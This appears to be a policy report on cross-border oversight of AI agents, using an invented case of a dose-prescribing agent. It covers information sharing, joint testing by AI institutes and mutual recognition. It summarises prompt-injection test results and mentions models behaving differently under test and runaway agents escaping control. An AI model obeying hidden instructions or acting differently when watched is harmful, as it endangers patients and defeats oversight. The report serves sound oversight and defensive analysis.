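The fuller report should let an investigator work out what happened without starting over. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) separates the information that belongs in a report from the information a company should keep and supply on request, and singles out the agent's tools and reasoning traces as evidence of causes. B's report could therefore be short, giving the agent's version, the instructions in force, the number of patients involved and the steps already taken to protect them. B would preserve the supporting logs and traces, and ask C to preserve the model. The ministry would tell clinics and pharmacies at once if patients were still in danger, and publish a version of the report without names when the investigation ended.

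## Exchanging information between governments

The firm in B sells its agent in several countries, so another country's health ministry may have received reports of patients fainting long before A's hospitals saw any cases. That ministry has no duty to tell A, and its own law may stop it from sending more than a sentence or two even if it wants to.

### What governments can pass on, and what stops them

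| Information | What A's ministry could do with it | What usually blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about a faulty version | Suspend dose changes the same day | Secrecy classification; reluctance to harm a home company |
| Incident report | See whether patients elsewhere had the same symptoms | Statutory confidentiality; patients' data |
| Test results | Compare the old and new models | Promises to the developer; secrecy classification |
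| Audit findings | Learn whether anyone already knew of the fault | Trade secrets; a criminal investigation |
| Registry data | Find a sub-agent's supplier | The registry's disclosure rules; commercial interest |
| Identity of a principal | Question whoever the agent was acting for | Data protection; a criminal investigation |

Warnings are the easiest information to share because they can leave out almost everything confidential. For example, a warning that "the version released on 1 June doubles some doses" identifies no patients and reveals no trade secrets, but A's ministry could act on it within the hour.

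Statutory confidentiality covers most of the other items. Regulators often collect information under laws that forbid them to disclose it except through a "legal gateway", a provision that allows disclosure to certain recipients for certain purposes. Article 78 of the EU AI Act is one such gateway. It lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. If the AI Office held test results on C's model, A would need such an arrangement to receive them, ideally one negotiated before patients start fainting.

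A company can also consent to the exchange. Companies that plan to merge often sign waivers so that competition authorities in different countries can discuss their files. A's ministry could require a waiver before it authorises the agent. In the waiver, B would agree that any regulator with information about the agent may send that information to A.

Officials who hold a classified document usually can't release it without the agreement of the agency that wrote it. Intelligence services get around this with a "tear line", below which they write a version of the report that omits sources and methods. Data protection is a smaller problem for most of the items, because the sender can remove the names. It is an obstacle when A wants to know who a principal is, because A is then asking for the name itself.

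Prosecutors hold information back because they don't want to alert a suspect or spoil a trial. They have less reason to withhold a version number than an employee's emails, so the ministry should ask for the two separately. Commercial interest is harder to deal with, because an official who wants to protect a national company can delay the reply. The ministry can ask for the legal ground for a refusal, as it would with a company, and can put the same question to countries that have no AI company to protect.

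### Four channels for a request

Several AI security institutes have signed memoranda with each other, starting with the American and British institutes in April 2024. The memoranda let staff exchange methods and findings, and some institutes also test models together. But the memoranda are not binding, and an institute that tests a model with the developer's permission can share only what the developer has agreed to. The memoranda also do not directly help countries that have no institute.

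Regulators of the same industry often have a network with a named contact in each country. Members of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, for example, use a standard form to tell each other about dangerous devices. If A belongs to such a network and its law treats the prescribing agent as a device, the network is probably the ministry's best way to reach its counterpart in B. It is less useful for reaching C, where the health regulator may have no authority over a general-purpose language model.

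Cybersecurity agencies are the fastest channel because their emergency teams already exchange warnings day and night. They label each message under the Traffic Light Protocol, where "red" restricts it to the people who received it and "clear" allows publication. A's team might learn within an hour that attackers are hiding instructions in referral letters, but a red label would stop it from telling the clinics. It should immediately ask the sender for a version it can pass on. These teams deal with attacks, and may have no interest in an agent that gets doses wrong when no attacker is involved.

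Mutual legal assistance is the formal route for obtaining evidence in criminal cases. A prosecutor in A drafts a request, which A's justice ministry sends to the central authority in C. That authority checks the request against C's law and passes it to a local prosecutor or court, which obtains the evidence and returns it by the same route. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Many countries also refuse to help unless the conduct would be a crime under their own law. The health ministry can't start this process itself, and it would be a poor way to protect patients already taking the tablets.

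### The five-country guidance on agents

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the most detailed advice on agents that several governments have issued together. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand wrote it, and CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

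The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should introduce agents in phases and widen their autonomy only as evaluations support it. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity in a trusted registry, and systems should reject any agent not listed there. People should decide which actions need human approval, because an agent left to decide this could exempt itself. The agencies also want detailed logs that agents cannot alter, and a way to return to an earlier version when behaviour becomes unpredictable.

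A ministry that took this advice literally would not authorise the prescribing agent, because changing a heart patient's dose is both risky and sensitive. It could still use the document as a checklist for a narrower service, such as an agent that reminds patients to book a blood test.

The agencies also ask security practitioners and researchers to work with developers and governments to compile information about threats, and to share the findings of their evaluations. But the guidance creates no common database, request form or deadline, and gives no agency a right to see another's files. If the Canadian agency learned of a dangerous fault in an agent that New Zealand's hospitals use, the guidance would not oblige it to tell New Zealand. The five countries have a long-standing intelligence alliance and may well exchange such information privately. A is outside the alliance, so it can read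 the public guidance but would not receive information exchanged this way.

IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, issued something similar in May, a non-binding toolkit for supervising AI, including agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). The toolkit may lead regulators in different countries to ask firms the same questions, but it does not give them access to the answers other regulators receive.

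### How securities regulators exchange evidence

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) has also run a system through which regulators exchange evidence since 2002. If a trader in one country buys shares through a broker in a second, using a company registered in a third, no single regulator can see the whole transaction, just as no single government can see the whole prescribing agent.

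Before 2002, some regulators had built up networks of bilateral agreements, which IOSCO (2022) describes as complicated and cumbersome. Covering every pair among 130 regulators would take 8,385 such agreements. The regulators now use one text instead, the Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding.

IOSCO's *MMoU Frequently Asked Questions* explains what a regulator must show before it may sign the memorandum. The regulator must be able to obtain records that reconstruct a trade, including bank and brokerage records, and to identify the client and the people who control any company involved. It must be able to take statements, at least from willing people. It must also explain what it can do if someone refuses to hand over records. If it lacks the power to obtain information itself, it may do so through another public body in its country. Secrecy laws, including those on banking, must not block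 the exchange of information.

A regulator must also be able to help a foreign regulator when nobody has broken the law in its own country. Otherwise, a fraudster could keep records out of investigators' reach by storing them in a country where the fraud had no victims.

Under the memorandum, a regulator may use the information it receives for the purpose stated in its request and for related enforcement, including court cases. It needs the sender's consent for any other use. A regulator may refuse a request if helping would break its own law or be against the public interest, or if it has already begun criminal proceedings against the same people over the same facts.

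A regulator that wants to join goes through these steps:

1. It answers nine questions about its powers and attaches the laws that support each answer.
2. One of seven verification teams, made up of experienced enforcement staff from other countries, checks the answers and usually asks for more.
3. A larger screening group reviews the team's report and makes a recommendation. If it is negative, the applicant can respond first.
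4. Three senior chairs decide. The applicant can ask IOSCO's board to review their decision.

The process takes several months. An applicant whose laws fall short can go on a separate list, Appendix B, if it commits to seeking the missing powers. Signatories also monitor each other after joining. If one becomes unwilling or unable to help, another can raise the matter, and the chairs can end its participation.

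The memorandum is not legally binding, so its success depends on these checks and on regulators' self-interest. A regulator that refuses requests can expect refusals in return, and IOSCO makes signing it a condition of full membership.

Regulators made 56 exchanges in 2003 and 5,532 in 2021. IOSCO counted 6,359 in its annual report for 2024, including exchanges under a newer agreement. That is about 49 for each of the 130 signatories, or roughly one a week. The figures show heavy use but do not measure how long the answers took or how many were complete.

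The newer agreement, IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding*, dates from 2017. Its signatories can also obtain audit papers and telephone and internet records, compel people to attend interviews, and advise each other on freezing assets, according to *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page by Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC. Jurisdictions have been slower to apply than IOSCO expected. Only 32 had done so by the end of 2024, perhaps because many would first have to persuade their parliaments to grant intrusive new powers.

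European privacy law also required European regulators to have safeguards before sending personal data abroad. IOSCO dealt with this through a separate arrangement. By the end of 2024, 63 members had signed it, including 33 from outside the European Economic Area.

### Which parts would work for agents

The most useful part to copy is the list of information every member must be able to obtain. For agents, it might include the deployer's name, the model version on a given date, the instructions in force, the activity logs for a stated period and any incident reports about that version. C's government could not join until it had the power to get the version history from its developer, so A's ministry would not discover during an emergency that C lacked that power.

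The rule on helping when nobody has broken local law matters even more here, because a model that causes wrong doses in A may break no law in C. Limits on how the information is used would also transfer easily. A could promise to use C's answers to protect patients and enforce its licence, and not to pass them to its own software firms.

Other parts of the memorandum depend on conditions that often don't exist for AI agents. Almost every country requires brokers to keep records of trades, but many have no law requiring deployers to keep an agent's logs. Most countries also have an obvious securities regulator, while authority over an agent that prescribes medicine may be split between a health ministry, a privacy regulator and an AI office. The memorandum allows a member to obtain information through other public bodies, so each government could name one body as its contact point and have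 it deal with the others.

Reciprocity would also be weaker, because many countries have stock exchanges but only a few have developers of leading models. C would receive hundreds of requests and make hardly any. But C cannot see what happens to A's patients, so A could provide monthly figures on outcomes, without names, in exchange for version histories and test results.

Regulators use the memorandum mainly for enforcement, once they suspect a violation. A's ministry needs help earlier, while it is still unsure whether the agent or a mislabelled laboratory result is at fault. An agreement on agents should therefore also cover routine supervision and unsolicited warnings. IOSCO has recently written guidance for its members on giving help without being asked.

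Most major crypto companies operate worldwide, but an IOSCO review from October 2025, reported by Mondo Visione, found that regulators made relatively limited use of existing channels for sharing information across borders because countries were still writing their own rules. An agreement to share information about AI agents would probably also be little used at first, since a regulator can't share records that its own law does not yet let it collect.

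### How many countries cooperate on AI

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) compares how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of advanced AI. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published it in November. Researchers looked for public evidence on 130 specific questions, such as whether a country had signed a cooperation agreement involving AI, and used the answers to grade each country from S (the highest) to D on 22 indicators. The grades cover laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026 and actions from January 2024 onwards.

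Over half of the countries had relatively stable arrangements (a grade of S or A) for taking part in international bodies and standards work. Fewer than 30% (seven countries at most) had them for sharing risk information and holding joint exercises. The share was also below 30% for cross-border enforcement, settling disputes and accepting each other's certificates, which were graded as a single indicator. Only about a quarter had them for incident reporting, and governments can't pass on incident reports they don't receive.

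Qiao and colleagues publish results only for whole indicators, so their results don't show how many countries have cooperation agreements or how many have carried out joint investigations. Either number could be more than seven. To get an A for cross-border enforcement, a country needs a joint investigation or similar cooperation, a ruling on a foreign AI provider, and either a way to handle cross-border complaints or a review of foreign services. A country with only a joint investigation gets a B, and one with only a signed cooperation agreement gets a D, the same grade as a country with nothing.

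Conversely, a country can get an A on the indicator for sharing risk information without sending anyone an incident report, if it takes part in one multinational exercise and puts its name to joint guidance. The five-country guidance on agents would count towards an A for Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, which are all in the sample.

Qiao and colleagues warn that "No" means only that they found no evidence in the sources they searched, so the comparison will miss secret agreements and informal calls between officials. Thirteen of the 24 countries are rich, and the researchers chose the sample partly because public information was available, so cooperation may well be rarer in the rest of the world. The comparison is decent evidence that governments meet about AI more than they exchange information about it, but A can't use it to work out how many potential partners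 it has.

### The ministry's request to B and C

Suppose B's logs show that the agent began raising doses on the day C replaced the model. The ministry has contacts at B's health regulator and C's AI security institute, but it has a confidentiality agreement only with B's regulator.

On the first day, it sends each of them a warning with the agent's name, the model version, the date of the change and the number of patients in hospital. It doesn't need an agreement to do this, because it is giving information away and the warning names no patient. It attaches a short request to each warning, in the form that securities regulators use: the facts, the law it is enforcing, the information it wants, how it intends to use that information and when it needs a reply.

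It asks B's regulator whether anyone else has reported fainting since the change, and what the last inspection of the firm found. The regulator replies on day three that it has 14 complaints from two other countries, a total it can send without any confidential details. The inspection report would normally take weeks, because B's law gives the firm time to object. But B signed a waiver when A authorised the agent, so the report arrives on day six. It shows that inspectors had found no software check on dose increases.

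C's institute tested the new model before release, but it declines to send A the results because it promised the developer confidentiality and has no memorandum with A. The ministry then asks the institute to put one question to the developer, about whether the new model follows numerical limits less reliably than the old one. The institute agrees because it also wants to know. The developer consents to a one-line answer, which reaches A on day 20 and confirms the suspicion.

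Meanwhile, C's prosecutors have begun to investigate whether the developer's staff concealed failed tests, and they won't release any emails. If A's prosecutors want the emails for a case against the firm in B, they will have to use mutual legal assistance and may wait until the following year. C will have replaced the model at least twice more by then.

The ministry can protect its patients without those emails, because the 14 complaints and the missing software check are enough reason to stop dose changes by the end of the first week. The evidence that takes longer to arrive will mainly help decide who pays.

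An answer of "we have no record of this" would have been harder to use, because it can mean that nothing happened, that nobody had to report it, or that the official is not allowed to admit to having a record. The request form should therefore have separate boxes for "we hold nothing", "we hold something we cannot share" and "we cannot say", so that the ministry knows to keep looking even if the answer is "we cannot say".

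### How widely to share

Small countries gain the most from pooled reports. Suppose that in A, four patients a month normally faint badly enough to need hospital care, and a fault in the agent adds two more. Six or more cases would occur by chance in about one month out of five, so the ministry would have no reason to suspect a fault. If ten such countries pool their figures, they will see 60 cases where they expected 40. A total that high would occur by chance in only about one month out of 500.

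But wider sharing makes leaks more likely. If each government has a 1% chance of leaking a given file in a year, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five governments and 73% with 130. Some recipients may also misuse the information without leaking it. A government could pass a developer's methods to its own companies, or use a principal's identity to find a journalist whose agent had asked questions it disliked. Developers that expect leaks or misuse will tell their home government less.

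Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expect like-minded allies to cooperate most deeply on AI, because larger groups, especially those that include rivals, have less common ground. They favour many overlapping networks over one central body, partly so that a failure in one does not stop the others. However, a ministry with two officials working on AI may have to fill in a separate form for each of ten networks, and the experience of securities regulators before 2002 suggests that this burden grows as more countries join.

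Different information can go to different groups. A warning to stop using a version of the agent should go to every country where the agent operates, because patients are in equal danger in all of them and the warning is of little use to an attacker. The exact wording of a hidden instruction that hijacks the agent should go only to those who can fix the flaw, until they have fixed it. People's names should go to one authority at a time, for one stated case, and governments with a record of persecuting critics should not receive them.

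Poorer countries are the most likely to be left out, since they have fewer officials to answer requests and often lack the laws they need to qualify to make their own. Leaving them out also hurts other countries. If a cheap agent sells mainly in poorer countries, its faults will appear there first, and rich countries that share information only with each other will learn of them late.

IOSCO's experience suggests that strict entry conditions need not permanently exclude countries that don't yet meet them. When its memorandum had 67 signatories, DerivSource reported that another 43 jurisdictions had gone through verification but still had legal obstacles to remove, and that regulators in emerging markets were changing their laws to qualify. By February 2026, the memorandum had 131 signatories. Mondo Visione (2026) reported that the newest signatory at IOSCO's 2026 annual meeting was Belize,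 which has fewer than half a million people. IOSCO helps by commenting on draft laws before a country applies, though the wish for full membership probably helps more. No organisation for supervisors of AI agents yet offers a membership that attracts countries in this way.

Changing a law can take years, and A's patients are already taking the tablets. A network for agents could therefore send safety warnings to any country that names a contact with a working telephone number, and apply its entry conditions only to countries that want access to confidential files. Neighbouring countries could also share one office that meets those conditions, so that a ministry with two officials would not have to meet them alone.

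## Testing agents jointly and accepting another country's results

Besides sharing information they already hold, governments can test an agent together, or one can rely on a test that another has run. Under mutual recognition, they agree in advance to accept each other's tests or inspections instead of repeating them. Several governments have already tested agents together. Mutual recognition is well established for medicines, but governments are still several steps away from using it for agents.

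### Why governments test together

The first reason is cost. Suppose writing a good set of test conversations for prescribing agents costs €400,000, and running it in one country's language costs another €20,000. Ten countries would spend €4.2 million in total if they worked alone, but €600,000 if they shared one set.

Joint tests also cover more languages and settings. *MAPS* (2025), a set of agent tests in eleven languages, found that agents tend to perform worse and become easier to attack in languages other than English. C's institute may have nobody who can judge a conversation in A's language, but A has many nurses who can.

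Finally, a shared test makes results comparable. Without one, if C's institute reports that an agent passed 97% of its tests and A's ministry reports 91%, the agent may perform worse in A, or the two may have counted different things as a pass.

### The international network of institutes

The main forum for this work is a network of government institutes that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflects a narrower focus on measuring what AI systems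 can do.

The network (NAAIMES) completed its first common guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) advises evaluators to score every model's answers by the same criteria. Evaluators may give models different instructions if they want to find out the best each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

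A's ministry wants to know how often an agent breaks a dose limit, but it can't use this guidance as a protocol for testing that. The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the ministry's question involves both. Members agree that evaluators should test whole systems and not only models, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists how to do so as unresolved. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) offers one member's advice, including realistic test environments and thresholds that suit the intended use. The network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

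### Three joint exercises

The network has published reports on three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews those reports to establish what each member did.

| Exercise | Leaders | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | One model on three sets of questions, one of them in 14 languages |
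| Second, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan; United Kingdom for cybersecurity | Two models on over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, and hacking tasks |
| Third, July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; United Kingdom for cybersecurity | Agents with tools, in nine languages, and hacking tasks |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second exercise, which covered ten languages, including French and Telugu. An AI model scored the answers and people checked the scores. Adan and colleagues report that the human reviewers disagreed with the model's scores on more than 5% of answers in six of the languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese.

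Only the third exercise concerns agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results and names only Singapore and the UK as leaders. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also names Japan.

In the part on fraud and data leaks, Singapore's institute gave two unnamed models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests, but a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the agent could do damage by being careless, such as by posting a tweet that contained a password.

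Two other models judged each run, as did people who knew the language. They examined the agent's reasoning and tool use as well as its final answer. An agent passed by refusing a harmful task, ignoring a hidden instruction, or doing a harmless task safely. It failed if it refused a harmless task, so the pass rate measures usefulness as well as safety.

The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Both did worse than the models in the earlier conversation tests, although the tasks and models were different. One AI judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient, and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A ministry that let an AI judge score its tests unchecked would probably get results that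 were too favourable.

The differences between languages are less certain. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The larger model passed 57% of the tasks in English and 47% in Farsi, a gap that could be due to chance.

Canada's institute found that when an innocent request came with a hidden malicious instruction, the agents were harder to hijack in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the models were worse at following the injected Farsi text and at operating the translated tools, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they improved. A's ministry should therefore pair each dangerous test with a harmless version of the same task. If the agent completes neither, it may appear cautious only because it lacks the skill, which the next update may give it.

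The cybersecurity part is closer to a comparison between laboratories, because the UK's institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia each ran tests. They used 119 hacking puzzles and two openly available models, started from the same settings, and then varied one setting at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the AI Office's role.

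The models solved about half of the puzzles in the easier set on some attempts but not on others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide. Ten attempts reduced the uncertainty only slightly more than five did. Doubling the amount of text a model could process made almost no difference. Faults in the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, and one puzzle directed the agent to a file that did not exist.

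The testers also found that one of the two models did worse when they raised its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is. The report calls this model Model E in its analysis but Model F in its closing summary. A government that plans to rely on another country's tests should ask for the records of the test runs as well as the report.

Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the network as of October 2026. Two members have worked together separately. Singapore AISI described a joint evaluation of agents and data leaks with its Korean counterpart.

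### How medicine regulators came to accept each other's inspections

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, but the part about medicine factories never fully took effect. They began again in 2014, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started observing audits of the EU's national inspectorates. In 2017 they revised the agreement, and the EU confirmed that the FDA's inspections were equivalent to its own. On 1 November 2017 the FDA began relying on the inspectorates of eight EU countries. It assessed the others one at a time and accepted the last, Slovakia's, in July 2019.

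The agreement spares both sides many routine inspections of the same factories, so they can send inspectors to countries where they see greater risks. Since July 2019, European importers have also not had to re-test batches of covered American medicines that the manufacturer has already tested in the United States. In 2023 the two sides extended the agreement to veterinary medicines.

Two regulators with plenty of staff and similar rules took 21 years to get from the first signature to full recognition of human-medicine inspectorates. The agreement is also narrower than its name suggests. Each side still decides whether to allow a medicine on its market, and can still inspect a factory in the other's territory if it has reason to.

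### The steps for agents

Governments that want to recognise each other's tests of agents could follow a similar path.

1. **Common definitions.** Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, report that experts do not agree on what an agent is, and suggest asking what a system can do instead. A and C could recognise each other's tests without settling the general question, but they would have to agree on what counts as a broken dose limit. In the 2025 exercise, people failed agents that started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while some AI judges passed them.
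2. **A common protocol.** This would fix the agent's version, tools and permissions, the number of attempts, the scoring rules, and the share of results that people must check.
3. **Evidence that laboratories agree.** Each laboratory would test the same unchanged agent without seeing the others' results.
4. **Checks on competence.** Examiners from each country would visit the other's laboratory, watch a test, and look at its staff, records and ties to companies. An international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, already covers much of this.
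5. **A right to re-test.** Either country could repeat any test, and the companies would have to keep the tested version available for this.

The third step needs some statistics. Suppose laboratories in A and C each hold 400 conversations in which a patient presses the same agent for a higher dose. C's laboratory finds that the agent broke its limits eight times, and A's finds that it did so 20 times. If both were measuring the same thing, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 30, so they should look for a difference in method, such as A's examiners arguing for longer. Even close agreement would not prove that both are right, because two laboratories that use the same lenient AI judge will overlook the same failures.

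The 2025 exercise provides little evidence of this kind, and its organisers were not trying to produce it. In the part on fraud and data leaks, Singapore ran the main tests for everyone. The shared starting point in the cybersecurity part is a better model for the third step.

### How an agent differs from a factory

A factory inspection can remain useful for years, because factories change slowly and regulators generally expect them to report major changes. But if the developer in C replaces its model every four months, and C's institute takes three months to test each version and send out the results, A will have current results for only one month in four.

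Unlike a tablet, which is the same wherever a patient takes it, an agent behaves differently depending on the tools, language and records around it. Factory inspectors also work from detailed written rules that regulators have refined over decades. Tabassi and colleagues conclude that general tests of agents are not enough for health care, which needs its own protocols, written with experts in the field. Those protocols would have to exist before two countries could compare how well they apply them.

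Agents are easier to check than factories in one respect, because A can repeat a test of the finished agent at home but has to send inspectors to a factory abroad. Recognition therefore helps A most with tests it can't do itself, particularly those that require access to the model's internals.

### Which of C's results the ministry could accept

Suppose A and C sign an agreement that lets C's institute send A its results on the new model, which confidentiality had previously prevented.

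| Result from C's institute | What A's ministry could do with it |
|---|---|
| Examination of the model's internals for signs that it behaves differently in tests | Accept it for that version, because A has no such access |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Accept a failure; repeat a pass with A's referral letters and tools |
| Knowledge of blood-pressure medicines, tested in C's language | Accept most of it; repeat a sample in A's language, with A's laboratory units and guidelines |
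| Obedience to dose limits in a simple test agent | Use it to decide what to test in B's agent, which has different software |
| Health of patients in C who used another agent with the same model | Treat harm as a warning, but not good health as proof of safety |

Bad results are more likely than good ones to apply in another country. If the model ignores dose limits in C, the ministry should assume that it may do so in A until a test shows otherwise. A good result in C could depend on something that A lacks, such as a pharmacy system that rejects excessive doses.

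A must run some tests itself. Only A can connect the agent to its own clinics' records and check whether it reads a kidney result correctly when a laboratory reports it in unusual units. A may also need to test for differences among its patients, such as having more people over 80 or more who take a traditional remedy that interacts with the tablets.

Under international guidelines from 1998, a country's medicine regulator can accept foreign clinical trials and ask for a smaller "bridging study" in its own population if it has reason to think the medicine might work differently there. A's ministry could do the same for language. Suppose B's agent is also on sale in C, and C's institute held 3,000 conversations with it in C's language, and it broke no limits. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate there is probably below 0.1%. A's ministry then translates 300 of the conversations and runs them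 on the same version of the agent, with the same tools.

If the ministry finds no failures, it has directly shown only that the failure rate in its own language is probably below 1%. To rely on the 0.1% figure, it has to assume that the language makes little difference. One failure would not disprove that assumption, because at a rate of 0.1% at least one would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Two or more would occur by chance only about once in 27 such tests, so the ministry should then run all 3,000.

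### Shared mistakes, low standards and unequal control

If many countries accept one country's test results, a mistake in those results can affect them all. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX without catching a dangerous flaw in its flight-control software, and regulators around the world relied largely on that certification. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The EU's aviation regulator then carried out its own review and test flights before it let the aircraft return in 2021.

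Suppose a laboratory has a 30% chance of missing a certain fault in an agent. If five countries test independently, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.2%. If one country tests for all five, the chance is 30%. A second independent laboratory would reduce that to 9%, which is a strong argument for always having two.

But separate tests can all miss the same fault. In 2018, regulators recalled batches of valsartan, a common blood-pressure medicine, because an ingredient from a Chinese factory contained a probable carcinogen. The factory had changed its process in 2012, and for six years neither European nor American regulators noticed the impurity, because nobody was looking for it. Five laboratories that run the same set of conversations could likewise all miss a fault, so the second laboratory should write some of its own tests and use a different AI judge.

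Recognition may also favour the lowest standard. If a pass in any member country counts everywhere, B will apply where the examiners play the most agreeable patients. The medicines agreement limits this danger because it covers inspections and lets each side make its own decision on each medicine. A could likewise accept C's finding that the agent broke the limit in four of 1,000 conversations, and still decide that four is too many. Regularly comparing results on the same agent would expose a lenient laboratory, and the others could suspend recognition until it improved. Companies will probably complain about any country that requires more than the common test, so the agreement should state that members may add tests for their own language, tools and patients.

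The third objection is that a few large states would control the tests and everyone else would have to accept the results. The network's record gives this some support. Adan and colleagues found that in all three exercises, the leading institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. For the 2025 exercise on agents, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring guides. Kenya has no documented role in running a model in any of the exercises, but neither does Canada, so national wealth does not fully explain the pattern. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger part.

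The division of work may affect quality. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network has no Indian member, and Kenya had no control over the scoring. The people best placed to notice the errors had little power to correct the method, though Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused them.

They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the exercise, and be allowed to publish separately and reuse the tests. A's ministry can ask for these terms before it contributes nurses and translations. It can also run many tests with Inspect and Moonshot, free testing software from the British and Singaporean institutes. It would still have to pay for computing and keep trained staff between exercises.

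A country that only receives results also depends on the larger country to keep producing them. The United States helped lead the 2024 pilot but did not take part in the 2025 exercise on agents. If C's institute stopped testing prescribing agents, A could continue the testing only if it had copies of the test cases and scoring rules, and staff who had used them.

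## Cooperation between rival powers and in multilateral forums

The governments that test agents together are mostly allies or partners. Their network does not include China, although the United States and China make the world's most powerful models, as Lim and Kok (2026) note in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

Suppose that C, in the invented case, has a rival, country F. Each suspects the other of spying, and neither would give the other's examiners access to its models. An agent that escapes from a test in C could still reach a hospital in F within seconds, and F's officials might mistake it for an attack.

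### Subjects on which rivals can agree

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They had thousands of warheads aimed at each other and kept building more, but the promise was useful because both feared starting a war by accident and a short message would reveal few secrets.

The much broader Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons outright but provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme. Even inspectors might have struggled to detect it, because vaccine factories and weapons factories use much of the same equipment.

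Runaway agents, which keep acting after their developers have lost control of them, are a good subject for a narrow agreement like the one of 1971, because neither C nor F wants them on its networks. Three researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describe a related danger. If two states use agents to attack and defend networks, each side's agents may learn that aggression works and draw both states into escalating cyberattacks. This scenario is hypothetical, but it gives rivals a reason to talk before anything like it happens.

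Rivals also have to be able to share the information without giving up much. C could tell F how it isolates tests from the internet, because C is safer if F does the same. For similar reasons, American officials in the 1960s let the Soviet Union learn about the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons. C would be much less willing to reveal which hacking tasks its best model can complete. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the United States and China might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Even companies in the same country find such exchanges hard to arrange. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

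### What the United States and China agreed in autumn 2026

After meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that the two countries had established an AI dialogue. He also said the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. President Xi then made a state visit to Washington, at the end of which both governments put the dialogue and an incident channel in writing.

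The American and Chinese texts are nearly identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese version in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has "AI" instead of "SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, so the two terms probably mean the same thing here. The difference could cause trouble if an official later argued that an ordinary agent, such as one that renews prescriptions, was not SI.

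The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. But Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the outlet that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make relations more durable.

| Subject | What the governments wrote | What officials said |
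|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Both: an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due by or in November | Bessent: it should cover tests of advanced models before release |
| Incident channel | Both: they agreed to establish one | Bessent: either side could quickly alert the other to a serious incident |
| Human control of AI | China: Xi called for coordination to ensure it | Trump: some "joint guardrails" are needed |
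| Humans in military decisions | Nothing | Bessent: the two leaders agreed on it |

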